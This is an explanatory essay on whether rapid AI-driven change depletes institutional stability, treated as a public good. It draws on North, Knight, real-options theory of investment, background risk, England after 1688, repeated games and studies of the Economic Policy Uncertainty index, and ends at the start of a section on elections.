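# Institutional stability as a public good, and whether rapid AI-driven change depletes it

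## What the question asks

Institutional stability is how well people can predict which rules will apply to them and how courts, officials and other people will apply those rules. A baker who signs a ten-year lease counts on a court still enforcing it in year nine, and a student who trains for six years as a pharmacist counts on the licence still being worth something at the end. One argument in economics and law is that people are willing to invest, start firms, learn trades and try new ideas because the rules around them stay predictable. On this view, everyone shares in this predictability, and artificial intelligence (AI) may deplete it by changing many institutions at once.

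The idea that institutional stability is a public good is much older than the worry about AI. James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1977 that predictable rules are "part of the 'public capital' of any society", a line that DBx (2018) reprinted with approval in *Quotation of the Day*. Buchanan also titled a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* "Law as Public Capital". The word "capital" suggests something that takes time to build, yields a return for years and can wear out.

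### Institutions and organisations

Most economists now use the definition of institutions that the economic historian Douglass North gave in *Institutions* (1991): "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These constraints can be formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. A patent statute, which gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a fixed number of years, is a formal institution. North's example of an informal one is the internal codes of conduct that guild merchants in medieval Europe enforced by threatening to ostracise anyone who broke them. Informal rules can become formal. Merchants carried their codes along the trade routes, commercial law grew out of them, and states gradually took over part of the enforcement.

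People also call the Supreme Court or a famous university an "institution", but in North's terms these are organisations. *Economic Performance Through Time* (North 1994), his Nobel lecture, compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players, which include firms, trade unions, political parties, churches and universities. A court is an organisation, and the requirement that it hear both sides before deciding is an institution. Either can survive without the other. A newspaper may close while reporters elsewhere keep checking each claim with a second source. A university may keep its buildings, staff and name while its degrees stop certifying that graduates did their own work, a loss that counts of closures and layoffs would miss.

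Existing rules also shape which organisations form. North observed that if the rules reward piracy, pirate organisations will appear, and if they reward production, firms will. He counted enforcement as part of an institution too. *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time* (North, 2005) explains that policymakers can rewrite only the formal rules, while an economy's performance also depends on norms and enforcement. A statute's wording can therefore stay the same while the rule people live under changes, because norms or enforcement have changed.

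### Stability, predictability, rigidity and quality

The argument depends on rules being predictable, which is different from the ordinary sense of stability, in which a rule stays the same. For example, the United States adjusts its income tax thresholds for inflation each year by a published formula, so the thresholds keep changing but anyone with an inflation forecast can roughly predict them. By contrast, a planning code can go unamended for decades and still be unpredictable if the outcome of an application depends on which official handles it.

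Legal philosophers have long drawn this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) sets out Lon Fuller's eight principles, from the 1960s, for governing through rules. Rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, practicable and stable, and officials should follow the rules they have declared. Fuller listed stability and official conduct separately because a government can achieve either without the other. Joseph Raz accepted that particular laws may change, provided that "open and relatively stable general rules" guide how officials make them. On Raz's view, much of what people rely on is the rules for changing rules. A business can cope with a new tariff schedule if it knows who may issue one, how much notice they must give and how it can appeal.

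People have long disagreed about which kind of law is more predictable. DBx maintained that a society that relies on legislation and administrative commands will have less predictable rules than one that relies on evolved law and convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham and other utilitarians took nearly the opposite view of judge-made law. They thought its sources were so obscure that judges were largely making it up as they went along, and they wanted written statutes instead. Both sides wanted predictable law, but neither measured how predictable each kind was.

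Rigidity is the inability to change a rule when it fails or when circumstances change. The Inter-American Development Bank's 2005 study *The Politics of Policies* called a policy stable if it changes in response to economic conditions or its own failure, and unstable if it changes with political whim. A stable policy can therefore still change a good deal. Yet political scientists often assume a trade-off between credibility and adaptability. According to veto player theory, the more actors who must agree to a change, the less policy changes, which makes a government's promises easier to believe and its mistakes harder to correct. *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* disputes this trade-off, using a simple formal model and some cross-national evidence. It argues that actors who must deal with each other repeatedly may cooperate well enough to keep their commitments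 and still adapt, and that having more of them may even help.

None of this settles whether a rule is good. The slave law of the American South and the apartheid law of South Africa are the standard examples of legal systems that officials could draft carefully and apply evenly while doing terrible injustice. Fuller thought cruelty was hard to reconcile with open, general rules, but most of his critics thought the two were entirely compatible.

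A milder case from economic history is the suq, the bazaar economy of North Africa and the Middle East, which North described and which has lasted for thousands of years. Weights and measures are only partly standardised, nobody publishes prices, and traders prosper by knowing more than the other party and haggling harder. Everyone understands how this system works, but it gives them no reason to build the courts and contracts that would make trade more productive, so it persists. North thought that institutions are usually not created to be socially efficient, and that formal rules, at least, serve whoever had the bargaining power to write them. Stable rules may therefore encourage people to make plans even when the rules are not worth keeping.

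### Risk and uncertainty

A person who cannot predict the rules may face either risk or uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed, either by calculation or from past statistics. Under uncertainty they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with similar ones.

An earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the examples. Anyone can calculate the odds of throwing a six with a fair die. A champagne producer cannot calculate from first principles how many bottles will burst in a cellar, but one who has kept records knows the proportion, treats the loss as a fixed cost and passes it on to the customer. An insurer who covers thousands of buildings can do the same with fire, but the owner of a single building cannot, because it either burns or does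 not.

Institutions help to move the boundary between uncertainty and risk. North counted the conversion of uncertainty into risk among the innovations that made long-distance trade possible in early modern Europe. Marine insurance began as occasional private contracts that covered part of a loss. Specialised firms later took it over, and by the fifteenth century their policies had standard wording that changed very little over the next three or four hundred years. By the sixteenth century, insurers were using printed forms with blanks for the ship, the master, the sum and the premium.

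Risk can presumably turn back into uncertainty as well. For example, an insurer might set the price of malpractice cover from twenty years of court awards. Those awards are a guide to future ones only as long as courts keep deciding such cases in much the same way. If judges start to admit a new kind of evidence, or hold doctors to a new standard of care, past and future cases no longer form one group, and the insurer faces uncertainty instead of risk even if patients behave as before. Institutional change often creates this kind of uncertainty. North wrote that it takes place where nobody can derive a probability distribution of outcomes, mainly because people keep changing the conditions in which they act.

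Knight qualified his distinction in two ways. He thought that for an isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable, because people act on how uncertain they feel. Later experiments, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, are evidence against this, since people tend to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Knight also doubted that anyone would want to live in a world where everything was "cut and dried". He wrote that people try to reduce uncertainty without wishing to be rid of it. The argument about institutions therefore needs only the premise that there can be too much uncertainty. Policy uncertainty, meaning doubt about what governments will do, when, and with what effect, usually mixes Knight's two categories, and economists track it with an index built largely from newspaper articles.

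### How fast institutions usually change

Whether change is fast depends on what is changing. The economist Oliver Williamson's *The New Institutional Economics* (2000) offers a rough scale. It sorts social arrangements into four levels, each of which constrains the one below it and receives some feedback from it.

| Level in Williamson | What it contains | Typical time to change |
|---|---|---|
| Social embeddedness | Customs, traditions, norms, religion | Centuries or millennia |
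| Institutional environment | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries |
| Governance | Contracts, the way firms and other bodies organise transactions | One year to a decade |
| Prices and output | Prices, quantities produced | More or less continuous |

Prices are not rules, so the bottom row contains no institutions in North's sense, but it is a useful contrast. A wheat price can change every minute without alarming anyone, while a property law that changed every month would make it hard to buy a house. Williamson gave the times as orders of magnitude and did not measure them, and he acknowledged at the start of the essay that economists are "still very ignorant about institutions". He also noted that economists had not yet found a way to treat technical and organisational innovation together, and a question about AI falls in that gap.

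Formal rules sometimes change abruptly. Williamson's examples include civil war, military occupation, a coup in Chile, a financial crisis in New Zealand and the collapse of the Soviet Union. He regarded these as exceptions, and as opportunities that reformers often waste. Change is usually slow. North explained that organisations owe their existence to the current rules and have built interlocking contracts around them, so almost any large change threatens some organisation's survival. His example of a whole framework collapsing was Eastern Europe in 1989, where the attempt to build a new one showed how little anyone understood about the process.

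### Five claims

The argument that AI may deplete institutional stability combines five claims. Each of them can fail on its own.

1. Predictable rules encourage people to take risks. This would be false if people invested and experimented just as much under shifting rules, or if security mostly made them comfortable. It would be true but unwelcome if the extra risks were reckless ones.

2. People who do not pay for predictable rules share in the benefit. That would make predictability at least resemble a public good, something that one person's use does not diminish and from which people cannot easily be excluded. Law & Liberty's *James Buchanan’s Final Thoughts on Freedom and Law* reports that Buchanan came to contrast a law with an apple: only one person can eat the apple, whereas a law works for each person because it binds the others too. The claim would fail if the benefit went mainly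 to those who can afford lawyers or lobbyists.

3. A change by one party can reduce predictability for everyone. A company that sends a court thousands of machine-written filings may gain from doing so, while every other litigant loses any idea of when a case will be heard. If outsiders can adjust cheaply, or if the change touches only those who agreed to it, there is no such effect to worry about.

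4. Simultaneous changes do more damage than the same changes spread out over time. Someone who faces one altered rule can lean on the others, and someone who faces ten at once may have nothing to lean on. But the damage might simply add up, in which case timing would not matter. A single upheaval might even cost less than decades of piecemeal reform, because it is over sooner.

5. AI is causing such change now. By December 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. Neither fact shows that any rule has changed. The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey believe that AI is already eroding civic institutions, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear a step-by-step loss of human influence over them. The claim would fail if institutions took AI up at their usual slow pace, if elections and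 trade disputes explained most of the present doubt, or if AI made rules easier to find, understand and apply consistently.

The argument depends more on the claim that predictable rules encourage risk-taking than on the claim about AI. If predictable rules don't encourage it, the other four claims lose most of their economic interest. If only the claim about AI is wrong, the rest would still apply to wars, revolutions and hasty reforms. Someone could also accept all five claims and still want to replace a particular rule immediately because it is bad.

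## How predictable rules encourage people to take risks

North thought that people devise institutions to create order and reduce uncertainty in exchange. Whether people then take more risks is a separate question, but economists have found at least three reasons to expect that they will. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one does little to weaken the others.

### The value of waiting

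A steel plant can make nothing but steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner can sell the plant only to other steel companies, which have the same problem, so the owner loses most of the money invested. Pindyck (1990) uses this example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* to explain irreversible investment, which is spending that a firm cannot recover if things turn out badly. Advertising is irreversible, and hiring is partly irreversible, because a firm that lets a new worker go does not get back the cost of recruitment and training. Firms can usually postpone such spending, and the value of waiting is what they gain by postponing it until they know more.

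Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and is certain to earn 11 a year forever, starting the year after it is built. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, that income is worth 110 today, and building now brings a net gain of 10. Building next year would bring the same gain a year later, which is worth 9.1 today, so the firm builds now.

Now suppose that a court will decide next year whether the plant may run at full capacity. The plant will earn 16 a year forever if the ruling is good and 6 if it is bad, and the two rulings are equally likely. Average earnings are still 11 a year, so building now is still worth 10. But a firm that waits will build only if the ruling is good, when the plant will be worth 160 and cost 100. A 50% chance of gaining 60 in a year's time is worth 27.3 today, which is more than 10, so the firm waits.

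Waiting a year costs this firm only 0.9 in today's money, because it gives up income worth 10 but saves 9.1 by keeping its 100 for another year. In return, it avoids an even chance of owning a plant worth 40 less than it cost, a benefit worth 18.2 today. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) turned this comparison into a general rule. A firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Economists call this the effect of "uncertainty", although in Knight's terms it is risk, since the firm knows the odds.

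Only possible bad news adds to the gain from waiting, because good news would not make a firm regret having built. If a good ruling would bring in 26 a year instead of 16, building today would be worth 60, six times as much as before. The gain from avoiding a mistake would still be 18.2, and waiting would be worth 72.7. Bernanke concluded that a project with a small positive value may deserve immediate approval while a far more valuable one should wait. The result holds even for people who enjoy taking risks.

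Business students usually learn a simpler rule, to invest whenever the expected income is worth more than the cost. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* cites the standard textbook on the subject, by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994), for the view that this rule gives the right timing only when the firm can reverse the investment.

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50 and stay there. Building now is worth $300, less than the $386 the firm can expect from waiting. Locking in the price on a futures market would not change the decision, because it would make the $300 certain without increasing it. The factory's cost would have to fall to $642 before the firm would build now, so a permanent subsidy would have to cover about a fifth of the cost. A subsidy available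 only this year could be much smaller, about $86, but only if the firm believed that the government would withdraw it. Pindyck suggested that governments that want more investment may do better to offer stability and credibility than tax incentives, though he derived this from theory and did not measure it.

Bernanke also modelled how people learn which outcome to expect, treating an investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles. The share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a good outcome, and each new observation adds a marble. With one marble of each colour in the urn, a single good outcome raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. With fifty of each, the estimate rises to only 50.5%. Bernanke proved that, at the same estimated odds, investors with more marbles in their urns commit more capital. Legal precedents accumulate in much the same way, so when there are many of them,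 one odd judgment barely changes what a lawyer advises. After a wholesale reform there are few precedents, so each early judgment can change that advice a lot, and clients have good reason to wait for the next one.

A single shock can stop investment across a whole economy. Bernanke imagined a country that imports energy, just after the exporters have formed a cartel that may not last. Firms can build energy-saving plants, which earn a middling return either way, or energy-hungry plants, which earn a lot if the cartel collapses and little if it survives. Suppose firms value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and the cartel has an even chance of surviving another year. Although idle funds earn nothing, firms will build neither kind of plant if energy-saving plants earn less than 82% of what energy-hungry plants would earn without the cartel, and energy-hungry plants under the cartel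 earn less than 82% of what energy-saving plants do. If the cartel survives long enough for people to believe it will last, the pause ends in a burst of building. A contested licensing law could presumably cause a similar pause in investment in a profession.

A firm has no reason to wait if its doubts will not be resolved soon. If the court in the first example needed twelve years to rule, waiting would be worth 9.6 and the firm would build now. By this logic, investors have reason to wait until next year when a country is in the middle of a legal reform, but not when its courts have been erratic for a century, though such courts give them many reasons to stay away. The delay can continue indefinitely if new doubts arise as fast as old ones are resolved. In models where a project's value keeps changing at random, a firm often does best to wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

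### Background risk

Unpredictable rules may also discourage people from ventures that those rules do not cover. For example, a nurse thinking of opening a café plans to return to nursing if it fails, so her decision depends partly on whether her licence will still be worth something. Economists call the risk to her licence's value a background risk, meaning one she cannot avoid and faces alongside the risk she is deciding whether to take.

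Suppose someone has wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, a common model of risk aversion in which people care about percentage gains and losses. A friend offers her an even chance of winning 25 or losing 19. The bet raises her expected utility by 0.006, so she accepts. But if, whatever she decides, she also has an even chance of gaining or losing 50 for unrelated reasons, the same bet lowers her expected utility by 0.013, and she refuses.

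Losing the 50 makes the bet worse by more than gaining the 50 makes it better. If she gains the 50, the bet is slightly more attractive than before, because 19 is a small part of 150, and it adds 0.009 to her expected utility. If she loses the 50, she is staking 19 of her last 50, and the bet lowers her expected utility by 0.036.

The background risk in this example is very large. If it were less than about a third of her wealth, she would still take the bet, so minor doubts about the rules would not stop her. She also has to take the whole bet or none of it. If she could choose her stake, she would take about 63% of the bet without the background risk and about 38% with it. On this account, people under unstable institutions should more often start smaller ventures than give up on starting one.

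In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) called people "risk vulnerable" if an unfair background risk, one that brings no gain on average, makes them more averse to every other independent risk. Such people invest less in risky assets when they also bear an unfair background risk. Miles Kimball reached a similar result in 1993 from a stricter condition.

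Risk aversion alone does not guarantee the effect. A risk-averse person who would make the same decision about a given bet at any level of wealth would ignore the background risk. But most people seem to become more willing to take risks as they get richer, a trait closely related to risk vulnerability. Bacon, Conte and Moffatt, in *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, point to field and laboratory evidence of this trait. The theory also holds under some departures from the standard model of choice. Freeman (2017), in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, proved a version for people who weight outcomes by how good or bad they are compared with the alternatives, as long as they evaluate the two risks in sequence and their utility for wealth is risk vulnerable.

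A more serious limit is that the two risks have to be independent. If the bet paid 25 exactly when she lost 50, and cost 19 exactly when she gained 50, it would work as insurance, and she would want it far more than she did at first. Doubt about the courts might therefore encourage someone to start a private arbitration service, which would do well if the courts did badly.

The background risk explanation applies even if the uncertainty never clears up or the venture can be reversed. It therefore covers the country with a century of erratic courts, where the explanation based on the value of waiting does not apply. It assumes that people dislike risk and cannot insure against it, which is more plausible for the nurse than for a large company with many shareholders. A safety net could also encourage people to start firms by reducing their background risk.

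### Credible commitment after 1688

In the examples so far, no one controls how the rules change. Often, though, someone can change them for their own benefit. A king who has borrowed money gains by not repaying it, and lenders who foresee this will not lend. To borrow, he needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would not benefit the person who made it.

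North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the English Crown could not credibly promise to repay its debts before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William and Mary replaced James II, but could afterwards. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, but refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it year after year. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628.

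According to North and Weingast, a king's wish to borrow again was often enough to make him keep his promises in peacetime, but not in war. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about the terms on which he can borrow in ten years, and early modern kings were often at war. North and Weingast thought institutions were useful because they made the king keep his promises when concern for his reputation would not.

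After 1688 the Crown could not change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament set aside new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government had not paid the interest. Parliament might have become as grasping as the king, but it could authorise only spending that the Crown proposed, and the courts were independent of both.

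The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40% of national income. The government paid 14% a year in interest on its first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, and by the 1730s it was borrowing at 3%. North and Weingast reasoned that lenders must consider a government safer if it can borrow far more at a falling rate.

Interest rates are the weaker part of this evidence. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790*, found that rates remained high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, and they were no lower than in European countries that protected property less. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. London's city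 government was also already borrowing at falling rates under the Stuarts, before the Revolution, and paid as little as 4% around 1680.

Predictable property rights can still discourage investment. *1688 and all that* (Hodgson, 2016) argues that English landowners had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century, but that their property rights were too rigid. Entails and family settlements stopped many owners from selling or mortgaging their estates, so they could not borrow against land to finance a canal or a mill. *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* (Works in Progress) argues that in places where growth stalled, ownership was so fragmented that nobody who improved the land could expect a return.

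Hodgson adds that a Parliament that met more often had more opportunities to interfere with property. In the early eighteenth century, for example, it began to phase out heritable jurisdictions, which were courts and offices that families owned and could sell. He attributes Britain's later growth mostly to war, which forced the state to build a modern system of taxes and credit, making it easier to borrow against land. He presents this as a hypothesis because there is little usable data on how much people borrowed against property.

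Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends a narrower version of the original thesis, in which the Stuarts could not credibly promise to respect Parliament and keeping the king short of money solved the problem. Parliament granted William III the customs revenue for six months, then another six, then one year, then four and then five. Cox calculated that Parliament could threaten to end grants worth 69% of William and Mary's annual income, compared with 7% of James II's. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. If Cox is right, taxpayers were willing to pay more because the king's own income had become less secure.

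The most direct evidence on private risk-taking comes from companies that improved roads and rivers. A company that has dredged a river cannot move the channel elsewhere, so its income depends on whoever sets the tolls. Bogart (2010), in *Did the Glorious Revolution Contribute to the Transport Revolution?*, traced what happened to such companies. Before 1689, promoters could obtain rights from either the Crown or Parliament, and several lost them in the upheavals of the Civil War and the Restoration. After 1689, few promoters lost their rights, and Parliament rarely lowered tolls it had already approved.

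Investment in roads and rivers rose sharply in the mid-1690s. Bogart still found the increase after controlling for interest rates, coastal trade, population, wages, harvests and foreign wars. But Parliament had also begun to meet every year, which made rights easier for promoters to obtain as well as to keep, and a single change in one country is not enough to separate the two effects. England after 1688 is good evidence that a government can raise more money when its power to break its promises is limited, but weaker evidence that secure rules made private investors bolder. The evidence that secure rules explain the Industrial Revolution is weaker still, because industry did not take off until around 1760.

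### Cooperation when the rules may change

Private parties have the same problem as the king and his lenders whenever a court cannot or will not enforce their bargain. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people trade once a year. If both are honest, each earns 3. If one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the victim 0. If both cheat, each earns 1. Within a single year, a trader earns more by cheating, whatever the other does.

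Repeated trading can change that. Suppose the traders value next year's earnings at 0.9 of this year's, and each stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Lasting honesty is worth 3 a year, or 30 in total. Cheating earns 5 once and 1 a year afterwards, or 14 in total, so both traders stay honest.

Now suppose there is a chance each year that a new law or technology replaces the game with another, in which nothing depends on how the two behaved before. Call this chance h. The traders should then value next year at d = 0.9 × (1 − h), and honesty pays only if

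3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

This simplifies to d ≥ 0.5, so cooperation fails once h exceeds about 44%. North and Weingast's king at war is in the same position, except that he places a low value on next year because his throne is in danger.

In a 2025 reply to Helen Toner, David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, argued that cooperation depends on people expecting the rules to stay the same long enough for them to benefit from cooperating, and that rapid technological change can destroy this expectation. He is right about the direction of the effect, but the limit of 44% a year in the example is very generous. The traders would stay honest even if their game lasted little more than two years on average.

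The limit tightens quickly if cheating takes longer to discover. If each trader learns of the other's cheating only after two rounds, a cheater collects 5 twice before retaliation starts, and cooperation fails once h exceeds about 21%. If discovery takes five rounds, the limit is about 3%, so the game has to last about thirty years on average. Manheim's claim is therefore much stronger for apprenticeships, pensions and long research projects than for traders who inspect each other's goods on the spot.

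Manheim worried most about games in which people do not even know the payoffs, as distinct from games in which they know the odds. He argued that cooperation will not emerge, or will not last, when the payoffs are unknown. The example also leaves out this problem, because the two traders know the payoffs and the exact chance that their game will end. Even with that knowledge, honesty is possible but not certain, because two traders who expect each other to cheat will both cheat at any value of h. They need some time under the same rules to find out what kind of partner they have.

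The example exaggerates the damage, though, by assuming that traders' past conduct is forgotten when a new game starts. If a reputation for cheating follows a trader into the next game, replacing the game matters much less. Predictability can even do harm. If two perfectly rational traders know that their tenth year is their last, they will cheat in that year. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. Cooperation can survive when the end might come at any time, and Manheim accepts that an unknown number of rounds makes it more stable. He supports his wider claim with historical examples and analogies but does not estimate how quickly rules would have to change before cooperation broke down.

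### When doubt raises investment

In some models, however, uncertainty increases investment. Walter Oi pointed out in 1961 that a competitive firm can profit from unstable prices, and Richard Hartman in 1972 and Andrew Abel in 1983 extended the idea to investment. Suppose a firm's yearly profit is the square of the price it receives. At a steady price of 10, it earns 100 a year. If the price is 15 in half of all years and 5 in the rest, it earns 225 in some years and 25 in others, an average of 125. The firm gains because it produces more when the price is high and less when it is low. Profit that rises faster than the price in this way is called convex, and it makes each unit of capital worth more when prices vary.

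Some kinds of uncertainty about rules discourage risk-taking less than others because people can adjust to them. When a tariff rises and falls, an importer can order more in the years when it is low, much as they would with a changing price. A baker with a ten-year lease can't adjust this way if courts enforce leases only some of the time, because the baker can't use more of the lease in the years when they do.

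The same doubt that delays a large investment can encourage people to take a small first step. In the example of the plant that costs 100, suppose that the firm cannot build this year but can pay 10 for a survey that gives it the right to build next year. If the plant will certainly earn 11 a year, that right is worth 9.1 and the firm will not pay for the survey. If the plant will earn either 16 or 6, the right is worth 27.3 and the firm will pay. Bernanke similarly noted that people may learn by investing, which can give them a reason to go ahead in some uncertain situations.

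Delay can also be expensive. A firm may need to build before a competitor does, as Pindyck noted, or before a patent or mining lease runs out. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that long construction times can also make delay expensive. A firm that has not started building when demand rises will miss the best years, while one that has started can often abandon the project if demand falls. Greater uncertainty makes missing those years more costly, so it can lead firms to invest sooner. A student considering six years of pharmacy training faces a similar choice. She can leave after two years if the licence loses its value, but if she waits two years for good news, she will qualify two years late.

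The plant example shows how much depends on these conditions. In each case below, the average income is 11 a year.

| What the firm faces | Value of building now | Value of waiting | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain income of 11 | 10.0 | 9.1 | Builds |
| 16 or 6, and it learns which next year | 10.0 | 27.3 | Waits |
| 16 or 6, and it learns which in twelve years | 10.0 | 9.6 | Builds |
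| 16 or 6, it learns which next year, and a rival has a 70% chance of taking the market if it waits | 10.0 | 8.2 | Builds |
| 16 or 6, it learns which next year, and it can then resell the plant for 100 | 28.2 | 27.3 | Builds |

The last case is rarer than it looks, because the firm would need to recover at least 98 of its 100, and a bad ruling also lowers the plant's value to other buyers. Bernanke made this point about second-hand markets in general. One owner can sell the plant to another, but someone in the economy still has to own it, so bad news lowers the resale price.

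New rules also tend to affect a whole trade at once, which makes waiting more attractive. If a law makes pharmacies more profitable, new ones will open and competition will remove most of the extra profit. If it makes them less profitable, the existing owners are stuck with their premises and fittings. Owners therefore keep only part of the gain from a good rule but bear the full loss from a bad one, which is the opposite of what Oi, Hartman and Abel assumed about prices.

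The effect of uncertain rules therefore depends on what people are deciding. A software firm that rents its computers by the month can start under almost any rules, because it loses little by stopping and may lose its market by waiting. But if a government announces that it will decide next spring how hospitals may charge, anyone planning to build a hospital has reason to wait, because building has a large cost that they cannot recover and the decision is only months away. Their rivals have the same reason to wait.

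## What studies of policy uncertainty have found

If these models are right, firms should postpone spending they cannot recover when a policy decision that affects them is approaching, and continue their other spending. Testing this requires a monthly measure of policy uncertainty. Nobody records that directly, so many economists count newspaper articles that mention it.

### Counting doubt in newspapers

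In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built the Economic Policy Uncertainty index for the United States from ten leading newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Miami Herald*. For each month since January 1985, a computer counts the articles that contain "uncertain" or "uncertainty", along with "economic" or "economy" and at least one of six policy terms: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House".

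Newspapers differ in size, so Baker and colleagues divide each newspaper's count by the number of articles it published that month. Suppose 20 of a general newspaper's 5,000 articles qualify, a share of 0.4%, while a business newspaper's share is 1.2%. To stop the business newspaper from dominating the index, they divide each share by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies from month to month. If the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points for the general newspaper and 0.3 for the business newspaper, both score 4. They then average the scores of all ten newspapers and rescale the result so that the average for 1985 to 2009 is 100. If the average score in those years was 2.5, a month with an average score of 4 has an index value of 160.

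The index jumped during both Gulf Wars, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and during the 2011 dispute over the US debt ceiling. Political drama alone does not raise it much. A larger newspaper archive contains more than 8,000 articles about the partial government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only about 1% of them mention both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike.

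To check the computer's work, students at the University of Chicago read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012. Following a 65-page guide, they judged whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The researchers then tried about 32,000 combinations of policy terms and kept the one that best matched the students' judgements. They left out "tax" because it picked up too many articles like a 1991 report on bond prices that mentioned tax-exempt securities but no policy. From 1985 to 2012, an index based on the students' judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The gap between the two indexes had almost no relation to economic growth, so the computer's errors were not systematically different in recessions. Political bias also made little difference, as indexes based on the five most Republican-leaning newspapers and the five most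 Democratic-leaning ones had a correlation of 0.92.

These checks show that the computer classifies newspaper articles well, but newspapers could still be wrong about how much policy uncertainty there is. Baker and colleagues therefore compared the index with other sources. Its correlation with mentions of policy uncertainty in the Beige Books, in which the Federal Reserve summarises what businesses tell its regional banks, was 0.54. Its correlation with the VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing over the next 30 days, was 0.58. So the index measures something real, but with a good deal of noise. It also captures falling uncertainty poorly, because only 5% of the articles the students counted were mainly about it, and even those push the index up.

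### Firms that depend on government

A high index often coincides with a weak economy, which would reduce investment anyway. Baker and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing firms that sell a lot to the federal government with firms that sell little. Makers of guided missiles and spacecraft earn 78% of their revenue from federal purchases, while most industries earn very little of theirs that way. The missile makers cut investment more when policy becomes harder to predict, and a recession that hits all firms equally cannot explain that difference.

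Their sample covered 21,636 listed US firms from 1985 to 2012. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the government, they estimated that a rise of this size goes with a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. The estimated fall in annual employment growth was 4.6 percentage points, more than the average growth rate of 3.4%. These estimates control for changes in government purchases. The fall in sales was not statistically significant, which suggests that the firms were holding back on investment and hiring and not just losing orders.

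Health care firms invested less when health care policy was more uncertain, and financial firms invested less when financial regulation was more uncertain. Defence firms did not invest less when national security policy was more uncertain.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the whole economy, so Baker and colleagues also used a statistical model that predicts each of several economic series from the recent values of all of them. In the United States, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 was followed by falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. A similar model of twelve countries gave similar results.

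Baker and colleagues offered three ways to read these figures. Policy uncertainty may harm the economy by itself. Bad economic news may create the uncertainty, which then does further harm. Or the index may reflect bad news that the model leaves out. They thought the last reading was hard to reconcile with their results for individual firms. Bad news clearly matters, though, because the estimated fall in industrial production shrank by about half when they put a survey measure of consumer confidence first in the model.

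If firms are waiting for news, those whose spending is hardest to reverse should cut it most. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used the same index and found this pattern among US firms from 1987 to 2013. When the index doubled, investment rates were about 8.7% lower on average, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment managers. The link was significantly stronger for firms whose investment was harder to reverse and for those that depended more on government spending. However, firms with specialised equipment may also suffer more in recessions, so this comparison does not completely separate the effect of policy uncertainty from that of a weak economy.

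Mergers provide a further test, because some cannot be delayed. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2017), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found that policy uncertainty deterred deals more when they were hard to reverse, and less when competition made delay impossible. The theory predicts both results. A general slump might explain the first, but it is harder to see why a slump would deter deals less when a rival could take them.

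### Elections

Using elections to study policy uncertainty avoids some of the problems of a newspaper index. Election dates are public, and the uncertainty elections create ends soon after the vote. Constitutions often fix the dates, in which case a weak economy cannot trigger an election. Countries also vote in different years, so, as Amore and Corina (2021) explain, researchers can use firms in countries without an election to estimate what firms elsewhere would have done without one.

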